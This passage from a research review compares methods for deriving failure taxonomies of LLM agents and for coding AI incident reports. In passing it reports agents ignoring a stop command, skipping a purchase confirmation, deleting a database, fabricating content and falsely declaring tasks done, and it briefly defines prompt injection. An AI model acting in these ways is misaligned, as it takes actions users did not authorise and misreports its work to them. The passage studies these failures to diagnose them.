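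Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that someone who knows how a system is organised cannot work out from MAST which of the 14 modes it is most likely to show. The criticism is fair, and Corbin and Strauss would make the same complaint about any list of categories that leaves out the conditions under which they occur.

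The MAST team thinks AppWorld may stop early because one supervisor deals with each of the other agents separately and no fixed workflow determines when the task is over. Magentic-One is also organised around a central agent, so a researcher could check whether it stops early too. If it did not, the missing workflow would be the better explanation for AppWorld's early stopping.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made five predictions in advance about the effects of organising agents in different ways. They compared five arrangements, keeping the model, tools and instructions the same, and had each one forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions. Three of the five predictions held in the expected direction. These concerned the quality of the forecasts, such as whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, rather than MAST's modes. The differences between pairs of arrangements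 were also not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study shows what a predictive account would require, but does little to provide one.

### AdaMAST and codebooks for single systems

By July 2026, several of the researchers who developed MAST had concluded that a fixed list could not be enough. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that no general codebook can name failures of a role that exists in only one system, or mistakes specific to a particular subject. For example, an agent in a programming contest may commit to a quick method when the problem needs a more thorough one.

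Their program, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a new codebook for each system. Nobody writes the codes by hand or annotates the traces. The program works in four steps:

1. It reads a sample of traces to identify the subject, the roles of the agents and signs of trouble such as loops or refusals.
2. It proposes codes of three kinds. System-level codes call for repairs to the software around the agents, role-specific codes for changes to one agent's job, and domain-specific codes for more knowledge of the subject.
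3. It merges duplicates and removes codes that the traces do not support.
4. Four language models independently label traces that the program has set aside. If their average kappa for broad areas of failure is below 0.75, or too many failures have no code, the program edits the codebook and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The three kinds of code are fixed in advance. For system-level and domain-specific codes, the program also lists likely failures first, then keeps those it finds evidence for. Only the role-specific codes come entirely from the traces. The procedure is therefore closer to Kelle's advice, which is to start from general concepts and fill them in, than to Glaser's.

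Cemri and colleagues compared codebooks from six domains, including mathematics, programming contests and a simulated marketplace. The mean Jaccard overlap between pairs was 0.14. This does not mean that each codebook shares only 14% of its codes with another. Two codebooks of 20 codes with five in common would have nearly the same overlap:

5 / (20 + 20 − 5) = 0.14

On this scale, about a quarter of a codebook would be useful in another domain, and the rest would apply only in the original one. When the researchers mapped the codes to broad families, such as looping, running out of memory for the conversation, and breaking format rules, the overlap rose to 0.50. This is the trade-off Sartori described, since the families cover more systems but specify less about each.

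Part of the low overlap follows from the design of the program, which looks for domain-specific codes every time. The codebooks for science questions and for the marketplace show how much this matters. They have 16 and 14 codes, and their six system-level codes are identical. The other codes concern matters such as physical laws in one case and bargaining in the other. If none of those match, the overlap is

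6 / (16 + 14 − 6) = 0.25

even though the two systems agree on every general failure. Other pairs differ more. The system-level codes for programming contests and for reading-comprehension questions have nothing in common.

It would also help to know how much two codebooks overlap when the program derives them separately from the same system. If that overlap were 0.9, an overlap of 0.14 between domains would be striking. If it were 0.2, most of the variation would come from chance differences in how language models name things.

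*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports four broad failure patterns that recurred across model families and types of task in 900 traces: acting without checking the facts, replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down when the task became demanding. A designer could use these as a starting point for almost any agent, but would still have to find out which facts that agent fails to check.

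### The practical value of local codes

A codebook written for one system should at least help that system more than a general codebook does. Cemri and colleagues tested this on 50 real software bugs with two coding agents, SWE-agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. During each task, the agent paused to check its recent steps for failures and repaired any it found. The researchers varied what guided the check. They ran SWE-agent once on each bug and Claude Code three times.

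| Guidance for the check | SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added check | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST's 14 modes | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| Local codes | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

For SWE-agent, most of the improvement came from checking at all and from having a list of named failures. It solved one more bug with local codes than with MAST, a difference that a second run could easily reverse. For Claude Code, the gap was five attempts out of 150, and because these were three attempts at each of the same 50 bugs, they are weaker evidence than 150 separate tasks. The local codes mostly helped Claude Code solve bugs that it had sometimes solved without them. They did not help it reliably solve any bug that it had always failed to solve before.

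The researchers also used the codes to choose among finished attempts. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each task, a language model had to pick a successful attempt from five recorded ones. Its accuracy for three different agents was 73.0%, 72.4% and 89.9% with local codes, compared with 68.5%, 69.0% and 88.8% with MAST, a difference of one to four tasks per agent.

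A further test weakens the case that the codes helped because they were derived from the benchmark they were used on. When the researchers replaced the Terminal-Bench codebook with one derived from olympiad problems, accuracy hardly changed. With the olympiad codebook, accuracy was 74.2% and 72.4% for the first two agents, at least as high as with the Terminal-Bench codebook. Cemri and colleagues attribute this to the selection program, which can ignore unhelpful codes and rely on general signs such as error counts.

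Local codes did somewhat better when the researchers used them to redesign a system. A language model repeatedly rewrote a team of agents after reading a diagnosis of its failures. On 655 olympiad problems, the final system solved 87.9% with free-text diagnoses, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with local codes. The gap of about 16 problems between local codes and MAST is the strongest result in favor of local codes, but it compares single runs of a search that could have ended with a different design if repeated. In a smaller test on 40 science questions, using codebooks from the wrong domain lowered the score by fewer than two questions on average.

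Whether a diagnosis is written as structured codes or as prose also seems to matter little. On a set of theorem problems, a prose summary led to a score of 61.1%, compared with 56.7% for structured codes of the same diagnosis, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The researchers conclude that a codebook's advantage is that people and programs can reuse it. That seems right, though it is a more modest advantage than finding the true categories of failure.

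### Comparison with expert labels on TRAIL

Four experts had annotated the 117 traces in TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, using 20 categories of their own. Cemri and colleagues derived a codebook of 29 codes without looking at those labels. They had the same four language models annotate the traces once with the experts' categories and once with the new codebook, and compared the results with the experts' labels.

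Kappa was 0.68 with the local codes and 0.52 with the experts' own categories. Requiring the models to quote evidence and discuss their answers raised kappa for the local codes to 0.73. These scores measure agreement on three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures. On the experts' 20 categories, kappa was about 0.34. The models could thus roughly identify the broad kind of failure, but their labels for the specific failure often differed from the experts'.

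TRAIL is also close to the independent comparison that the hand-coded incident studies lacked, since experts and a program both made categories for the same traces. A language model matched 28 of the program's 29 local codes to one of the experts' categories. However, at least 22 of those codes went into just five broad categories, such as "incorrect problem identification", which the program had divided more finely. The match therefore shows that the two codebooks cover much of the same ground, but not that they divide it in the same way.

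### Saturation in 3,211 failed debates

If fine categories are mostly local, it helps to know how many traces a team needs to find them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence from agents that debate a question. Each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may change its own, usually for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks and built their codebook from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

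They then drew random samples to see how many of the finished codebook's labels each sample contained.

| Traces sampled | Share of the 26 fine labels present |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Even the samples of 50 contained every broad category. This is unsurprising for the six broadest, which the researchers had set in advance.

The figures measure the recovery of known labels, which is easier than discovering new ones. A team with only 50 traces would not have the finished list, and might read a rare failure without recognizing that it needed its own label. The last row is 100% by definition, because the list came from the full set of traces. A failure that the researchers overlooked in all 3,211 traces would not lower any of the percentages.

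The table is still useful as a warning about rare failures. Agents misread the output of a tool in only 14 of the 3,211 debates. A random sample of 50 would include such a case about 20% of the time. If the systems behind MAST had a failure mode this rare, a random 150 traces would have missed it about half the time:

(1 − 14/3,211)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52

A team can therefore reach saturation after 150 traces and still miss a failure mode that will appear in deployment. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since an agent that deletes a database once in a thousand tasks is worse than one that often repeats a step.

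Pitre and colleagues tested coverage more directly by asking annotators to describe what went wrong in 200 of the debates before they saw the codebook. The researchers matched 93.4% of the errors described to a fine label and 98.1% to a broad category. This is a better test than kappa because the annotators were free to describe errors the codebook lacked. It still depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a match, and the debates came from the same collection that produced the labels.

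### Comparing failed and successful debates

The study also compares failures with successes, which Turner could not do. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that had ended with the right answer. Mistakes in reasoning occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so by Perrow's standard they are useless as a sign of failure. Agreeing too early occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, a ratio of about 3.5. Keeping to a wrong reading of the question after a correction was 7.5 times as common in failed debates as in successful ones.

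The highest ratio is partly due to definition, because a group that keeps a wrong reading until the end is very unlikely to give the right answer. Early agreement is more informative, since agents can also agree too soon on something true. The researchers used somewhat different instructions to annotate the two groups and advise relying only on large differences.

They also varied the design of the debates one feature at a time, which partly supplies the predictions that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov asked for. Giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but it led to fewer reasoning errors and more cases in which the group overruled a minority that had the right answer. These findings describe conditions and consequences, so they are closer to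 a grounded theory than the codebook is. They apply to debates among mostly small, openly available models. Pitre and colleagues expect that software agents and other systems with long tasks, files and many tools may fail in additional ways.

### Coding the errors of one application

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, the practitioners Husain and Shankar (2025) advise teams to read traces from their own application before deciding what to measure, instead of starting from a general codebook. A person who knows the subject should write free-form notes on at least 30 traces, usually about the first thing that went wrong in each, because an early error can cause later ones. The team then groups the notes into categories and counts the notes in each. A language model can help find more examples in a working pool of roughly 100 varied traces, and the process continues until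 saturation.

They use the terms "open coding" and "axial coding" for these steps, although their axial coding is only grouping and does not relate conditions to consequences. They also prefer a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", to a panel of annotators. This avoids long arguments about definitions, but the team cannot know whether anyone else would have seen the same failures.

Their main reason is that generic measures, which many evaluation products encourage, may have little to do with how a particular application fails. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a scoring guide before looking at any data. A hypothetical booking assistant might do well on general scores for politeness and accuracy while regularly offering appointments on days when the office is closed. Someone reading 30 conversations might well notice this failure, which nobody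 would put on a general list.

The AdaMAST results support this advice only in part. Local codes did slightly better than MAST in most comparisons, but the margins were small, and an expert has to spend time reading the team's own traces. A team could reasonably start with a general list as a reminder of what to look for, as long as it also records failures the list does not cover. A sample of 100 will miss some rare failures, but a team that keeps reading traces after launch can add them later.

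Practitioners also have less need for categories that transfer. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) presents a codebook based on 32 failures of coding agents and states that the codebook does not carry over directly to other kinds of agent, although the method of building it does. Such a codebook is enough for a company with one product, but not for the editors of an incident database, who have to file incidents involving coding agents, shopping agents and smart speakers under the same headings.

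## Language models as coders

The teams that coded AI incidents by hand derived their categories only once. A language model can repeat the derivation from scratch for a few dollars, with no memory of its earlier attempt. Researchers can therefore vary the sample, model or instructions and see which categories recur.

AutoTraceGT, a program from August 2026, makes this possible for execution traces. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one complete codebook at $0.74 to $1.91 with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, so a hundred would cost less than $200. They estimate that a person paid $25 an hour would cost $3.33 per trace, at eight minutes each.

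### How AutoTraceGT works

The program starts with open coding. A language model reads one trace at a time, in pieces of up to 50 messages, and carries a short memo from each piece to the next. It divides the trace into episodes and records a code of two to five words for each, along with the steps covered and a quotation of up to three lines as evidence. Lu and colleagues instruct it to name the kind of behaviour rather than the action. If an agent lists the same directory three times, the code should be "re-examines same ground without advancing" rather than "requests directory listing repeatedly". They also ban technical terms such as "hallucination" and tell the model to rewrite any code it could have written before reading the log. That last rule probably fits Glaser's approach, but nobody can check whether a model has followed it.

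Axial coding takes place after every batch of 30 traces. The model groups the batch's codes into categories, defines each category, and notes whether its codes come from successful runs, failed runs or both. It also proposes relations between categories, such as one behaviour leading to another, which it must support by citing codes or memos. Codes that fit no category go on a separate list.

Another component, the codebook manager, compares these categories with the existing codebook. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag one as a problem, and it logs a reason for each decision. It merges whenever it finds a compatible category. For example, "edit application errors", a category from software repair tasks, had nine supporting codes in the first version of its codebook. By the tenth version it had 84, and the manager had merged ten proposed categories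 into it, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits". The log makes this constant comparison unusually easy to check, but a reader may still disagree with the merges, since an edit to the wrong file and an edit with faulty indentation probably need different fixes.

The program stops when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions about categories for two consecutive batches. It then chooses a core category and writes a theory that relates the other categories to it.

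This stopping rule is looser than theoretical saturation. If each batch produced ten proposals, the program could stop even though each of the last two batches had added a category. Most runs ended well below the limit. In 12 runs on software tasks, the median share of additions in the last batch was 5.6% and the highest was 16.7%. When the researchers tightened the limit to 10%, one model needed seven more batches on average.

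GPT-5-mini's codebooks took three to six batches, or 90 to 180 traces. A random sample of 90 traces has about a 40% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of traces (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

The program also picks its traces at random, which departs from theoretical sampling. Lu and colleagues tried a version that used the emerging codebook to choose the next traces. It found about 99% of the estimated total categories and left fewer rare ones, but it took longer to reach the stopping point, so they kept random sampling as the simpler method. The slower version seems better for failures that are rare and serious.

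### Categories that people had and had not listed

Other researchers had coded failures by hand in traces from three benchmarks: household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), research questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop). Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT on the same traces without giving it the human categories. GPT-5 then judged which of AutoTraceGT's categories described the same failure as a human category.

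| Benchmark | Human categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Human categories recovered | Recovered in a single pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 63.6% |

The last column shows results from a single pass, in which GPT-5-mini coded as many traces as fit into one prompt and wrote the codebook. Working in batches seems to help, but the single pass also produced fewer categories (10 to 12), and a longer list has more chances of a match. The recovery rates in the fourth column are best read as approximate because they do not correspond to whole numbers of the human categories (8 out of 11, for example, would be 72.7%).

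These results are much closer to an independent derivation than anything in the hand-coded incident studies. People and a program worked from the same traces, and the program found most of what the people had found. The two analyses weren't fully independent, because the model may have read other lists of agent failures in training.

The judge was also a language model, from the same company as the coder. Two graduate students checked it by comparing 100 pairs of categories. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with the judge. Both students disagreed with the judge in eight cases, and in seven of these it had missed a match. The recovery rates may therefore be slightly too low.

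The same students examined the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that matched nothing on the human lists. They judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. One was "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The human taxonomy sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, such as planning, so it had no place for a failure between the plan and the action. This is good evidence for emergence in the weaker sense described earlier. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had mixed invented categories into the audit, because the students relied on the program's own memos and on excerpts from the traces, and we can't tell how readily they would have accepted a plausible category that was wrong.

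Some of the program's theories link behaviors to outcomes instead of only listing them. In web browsing, for example, clicking a visible button was associated with success, but clicking and then declaring the task finished without checking was associated with failure. The researchers supported this claim with a statistical model fitted to the same pool of traces, which is weaker evidence than a test on new traces.

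The AutoTraceGT study used new traces to test whether the codebooks could predict failure from the first half of a run. Scores were on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On web browsing, GPT-5 scored 0.358 when it predicted failure directly from a few examples, and a classifier using its AutoTraceGT codebook scored 0.498. On customer service tasks, the AutoTraceGT codebook scored 0.120, while a codebook that the model had written from a few example traces scored 0.202.

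### Repeating the derivation

Lu and colleagues also ran the program three times, on separate sets of traces, for each of 12 combinations of benchmark and model. To compare the codebooks, they used software that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors within each codebook and calculated the cosine similarity of the averages, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

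Codebooks from repeated runs of the same combination had a mean similarity of 0.923. Pairs of codebooks from different combinations had a median similarity of 0.791, and 95% of these pairs scored below 0.901. This gap suggests that categories are partly local and that chance differences in naming do not explain all the variation. AdaMAST's overlap figures lacked such a comparison.

The lower figure reflects changes in both the benchmark and the model. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the model. The resulting codebooks covered more of each other's categories than codebooks from different benchmarks did, so the traces influence the categories, and the model is not just repeating a list it would have produced for any task.

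Cosine similarity is less informative about the boundaries between categories. Suppose one codebook has separate categories for wrong-file edits and syntax errors, and another has a single category for both. If the numbers for the single category lie halfway between those for the other two, the codebooks' averages are identical and the similarity is 1, although only the first codebook distinguishes the two errors.

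Lu and colleagues tested whether the merge-first rule alone could have produced the apparent saturation, since a manager instructed to favor merging will add fewer categories as the codebook grows. They reran the later stages on software tasks with instructions that treated adding and merging equally. The average share of additions hardly changed, from 12.5% to 12.9%, and the run still met the stopping condition, but the codebook now had 26 categories instead of 20.

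Its similarity to the original was 0.957, higher than the average for repeated runs, partly because both versions used the same open codes. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that saturation does not depend on the merge-first rule, which seems right. But a single instruction also accounted for six categories that barely affected the similarity score. The general subject matter of a codebook seems to come from the traces, while the number of categories depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the program.

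The results also depend on the choice of model. All four main models came from OpenAI, so they might share habits that would not show up when they are compared with each other. On the software tasks, codebooks from Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 for GPT-5-mini. Models from different companies may also miss the same failures, because they are trained on much of the same text. This is a particular concern when language models code the failures of agents that run on language models. A model that tends to accept unchecked claims might fail to code the same behavior in an agent, and repeating the analysis with that model, however many times, would not reveal the omission.

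### From traces to news reports

Language models have mostly done narrower jobs on AI incident reports. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 9,705 news articles from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Its categories concern what people did about each incident, such as withdrawing a product or suing its maker, although the paper calls them a taxonomy of AI failures.

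GPT-5-mini listed the responses mentioned in each article and drafted a set of categories for each batch of 2,000 incidents. The researchers then compared the drafts by hand with an existing MIT taxonomy of 23 subcategories, drawn from 13 published frameworks. For whatever did not fit, they added nine subcategories, seven of them under four new main categories.

One of the new categories, "avoidance and denial", covers companies that reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred. Advice on managing risk would hardly recommend this, so it makes sense that nobody had listed it before reading about real incidents. The category emerged from the reports in the weaker sense, although people, not the model, decided that the existing categories were inadequate.

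Popchanovska and colleagues report that the new subcategories increased the taxonomy's coverage by 67%. That figure is the 9,629 labels in new subcategories divided by the 14,365 in old ones. The new subcategories account for 40% of all labels, which is still a large share for a taxonomy that was meant to be broad. They also found that rewording the prompt changed each category's share by only 1% to 3%. As with the railway reports, totals can be stable even when there are disagreements about individual cases. They reviewed 300 labelled texts by hand but give no agreement score.

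About 2,800 of the articles, or 29%, mentioned no response at all. A model can do nothing with these, and neither can a person.

Other projects use models only for deductive coding. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used Anthropic's Claude to apply MIT's taxonomies of AI risk to the whole AIID. The model first summarised each incident and assigned risk categories, then rated the severity of ten kinds of harm. For the ratings, it received only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some larger differences arose because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Such a tool cannot identify missing categories, so incidents as different as those involving Alexa and Kiro can get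 the same label.

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to apply a hand-made taxonomy of reparative actions to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On a sample of 200, the model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time for actions and 79% for the people or organisations involved. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

Models can also be accurate overall but apply some categories poorly. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models sort 6,639 incidents by a list of security risks. They estimated each category's precision, the share of incidents given that label that belonged there. Precision was 93% for "prompt injection", in which hidden instructions take over a system, but 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on how a system stores and looks up text.

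Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which describe flaws in technical detail. Only 342 came from the AIAAIC, and the researchers did not measure precision on any of them. They found that some categories overlapped too much for people to separate reliably. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, for example, is misleading content, a deliberate abuse of AI and possibly a way around content filters. On 46 incidents involving AI agents collected by another group, the models reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

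AutoTraceGT's results probably carry over only partly to news reports. A model with a trace of the Operator purchase could have found the exact point where the agent skipped the confirmation. But the AIID's summary omits the fact that Fowler had walked away from his desk, and deriving the codebook from summaries a hundred times would not recover it. The resulting codebooks might be very similar and still all lack the category "nobody is watching".

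A model may also know about a famous incident from its training and add details that aren't in the report. This is less likely with benchmark runs, which newspapers don't cover. Popchanovska and colleagues told their model not to infer anything beyond the article, and requiring quotations, as AutoTraceGT does, would also help.

Researchers could measure how much the categories change when they are derived from written accounts instead of traces. They could take traces that AutoTraceGT has already coded, have journalists write a short account of each, and derive a new codebook from the accounts alone. Categories missing from the new codebook would be ones that incident databases are unlikely to reveal.

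### Examples in the prompt

Researchers often show a model a few sample categories to explain the task. If those categories reappear in the results, it is hard to tell whether they came from the data or from the samples.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, December 2025) presents a failure taxonomy for agents that search the web and write long reports. Language models from five families did the open coding, using prompts that contained seed concepts from two earlier studies, including MAST. The team merged similar concepts and discarded rare ones, which left 51. Three human experts then helped the team reduce these to 14 categories under reasoning, retrieval and generation.

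Using five model families makes it less likely that one family's habits will dominate the coding. But all five worked from the seeds, so their agreement on a seeded concept is weak evidence that they would have found it from the data alone. The taxonomy includes failures that MAST lacks, such as fabricating professional-looking content, although that idea might have come from the other study.

The team then coded 36 records from two agents it had not used before, found no new category and concluded that the taxonomy was saturated. By the same calculation as for Wang and colleagues' 23 missed incidents, up to 8% of further records could still need a new category (95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08). Discarding rare concepts also makes saturation easier to reach, since new cases would be most likely to add rare concepts.

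The effect of examples is easier to see in Sachin Kumar's *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (October 2026). Kumar had a DeepSeek model code 56 humanitarian reports on 2019's Cyclone Idai to find out what kinds of information such reports contain. The prompt gave four example code names. Three of them, "casualty figures", "access constraints" and "funding-appeal status", became the most frequent code names in three of the candidate categories. Any disaster reports would probably mention casualties, so the examples may have influenced the names more than the content. Kumar accepts that the prominence of these categories reflects his instructions as well as the reports.

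Kumar's way of reducing the codes had at least as much influence. The model produced 1,360 codes, which software grouped into 382 clusters. Kumar reviewed only the 25 clusters that covered the most reports, so he never saw 57% of the codes. Some topics were left out because the model had named them inconsistently, which scattered their codes over several small clusters. The largest cluster on logistics covered as many reports as each of the last two clusters to qualify, but it lost an alphabetical tie-break. None of the final 15 categories records whether a report treats its figures as uncertain, although many of the codes concerned this.

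AutoTraceGT's instructions also include examples of good codes, such as "persists without adjusting strategy" and "repeat failed approach". Its core category for GAIA was "persistent repetition without adaptation". Lu and colleagues consider this a sign of convergence with the earlier human analysis, which described early errors spreading through later steps, but the category's resemblance to the examples in the prompt makes that less convincing.

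They did test the wording on ALFWorld, using three versions of the open-coding prompt, one with different worked examples. Codebooks from different prompts had a mean similarity of 0.932, about the same as codebooks from one prompt with the traces in a different order (0.929). So the examples don't seem to determine the codebook as a whole. However, the score is an average that can miss changes in individual categories, and the test did not compare core categories. The examples may also describe something agents really do, since repeating steps is the most frequent failure mode in MAST.

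### Human and model coders compared

Some studies have compared models with people directly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between Claude 3.5 Haiku and human raters on whether AIID entries matched a precise question. For a question about injuries and damage caused by self-driving cars, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a human rater and 0.56 between two humans. For a question about chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68.

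A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other without being a better coder. If one person interprets a rule too strictly and another too loosely, a model that falls in between will be closer to each of them than they are to each other. The model also had a weakness that is not visible in the overall figures. When raters judged only whether the harmful event in the self-driving question had occurred, the model's average agreement with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the people. Mengesha and colleagues treat the comparison as a basic check because it used only three or four human raters per question and a single run of one model.

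Inductive coding is harder to score than that task, which had fixed answers, because a good code can take many forms. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) used passages from interviews and online reviews for which several people had agreed on a label. The 100 passages in the test set had 94 different labels. Three experts and six small open models each coded 15 sentences, and the experts then rated all the labels without knowing the agreed ones in advance.

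Some models came closer to the agreed labels than the experts did, but the experts gave those models lower ratings. People did well on complex sentences and worse on simple ones, while the models did the opposite. The sample is small and much stronger models now exist, so the ranking may well have changed. The difference between the two ways of scoring is more important, because a model can match an agreed label without producing the code that experienced coders find most useful. Reporting only the match would hide this.

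Researchers who work alongside a model often rewrite its codes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), coders revised, replaced and deleted many of the model's suggestions about teachers' experiences, partly because it had turned emotional accounts into neutral language. One coder praised the time it saved but said he "remained the final interpreter of meaning". Codes for AI incidents could lose emotional detail in the same way. For instance, the code "stop command ignored" leaves out Summer Yue's run to her computer.

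### Objections to automated coding

Many qualitative researchers think that language models should not do this kind of work, however well they score. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, including Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose distinction between methods and methodologies appeared earlier. In reflexive research, analysts examine how their own position and assumptions affect their interpretation. The signatories argue that this requires a human researcher.

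*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026) sets out their reasons: models generate text from statistical patterns, so they cannot make meaning or reflect on what they are doing; qualitative research is something people do with other people to understand them; and the AI industry damages the environment and exploits workers in the Global South. The letter focuses on reflexive work, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin, 2025) goes further and argues that generative AI is not methodologically valid for qualitative coding.

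The first two reasons apply more strongly to some records of AI failures than to others. An execution trace from a benchmark contains no human experience to interpret, so a model probably loses little by labelling repeated steps. But to code incidents in which people became emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a coder has to understand what the relationship meant to the user. The version of grounded theory also matters. Charmaz's version depends on the researcher's own perspective, and a model has no equivalent. A model may also fall short of Glaser's ideal of an analyst with few fixed ideas, because it has absorbed far more of the literature than any student.

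Kumar cites interviews in which qualitative researchers raised a more practical worry, that a model that codes first would impose its interpretations and affect what they notice. This can happen whether or not models understand anything. An analyst given a list that includes "edit application errors" will tend to look for faulty edits and may pay less attention to why the agent was editing the file.

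Most of the published replies accept some of these concerns but oppose a complete ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that rejecting AI outright would isolate qualitative research and prevent its methods from developing. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but wants researchers to distinguish analysis led by AI from practices led by people. AutoTraceGT is led by AI. The study of 9,705 articles is between the two, since a model drafted the categories and people decided which to keep.

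Another reply, *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, points out that "generative AI" covers many different models, including open ones that researchers can run and adjust on their own computers. This partly answers the objection to large AI companies, though local models also use energy. Better agreement scores do not answer that objection, because it does not concern coding quality.

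*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, the model had counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the analysts had dismissed it. The analysts went back to their definition of reasoning and concluded that the model's label was right. Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute over their use.

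Teams that code AI incidents could use a model in this way without letting it set their categories. They would first code a sample by hand, have the model code the same reports without seeing their codebook, and reread every report where the codes differed. They could then notice something they had missed, but the model's codes could not influence their first reading.
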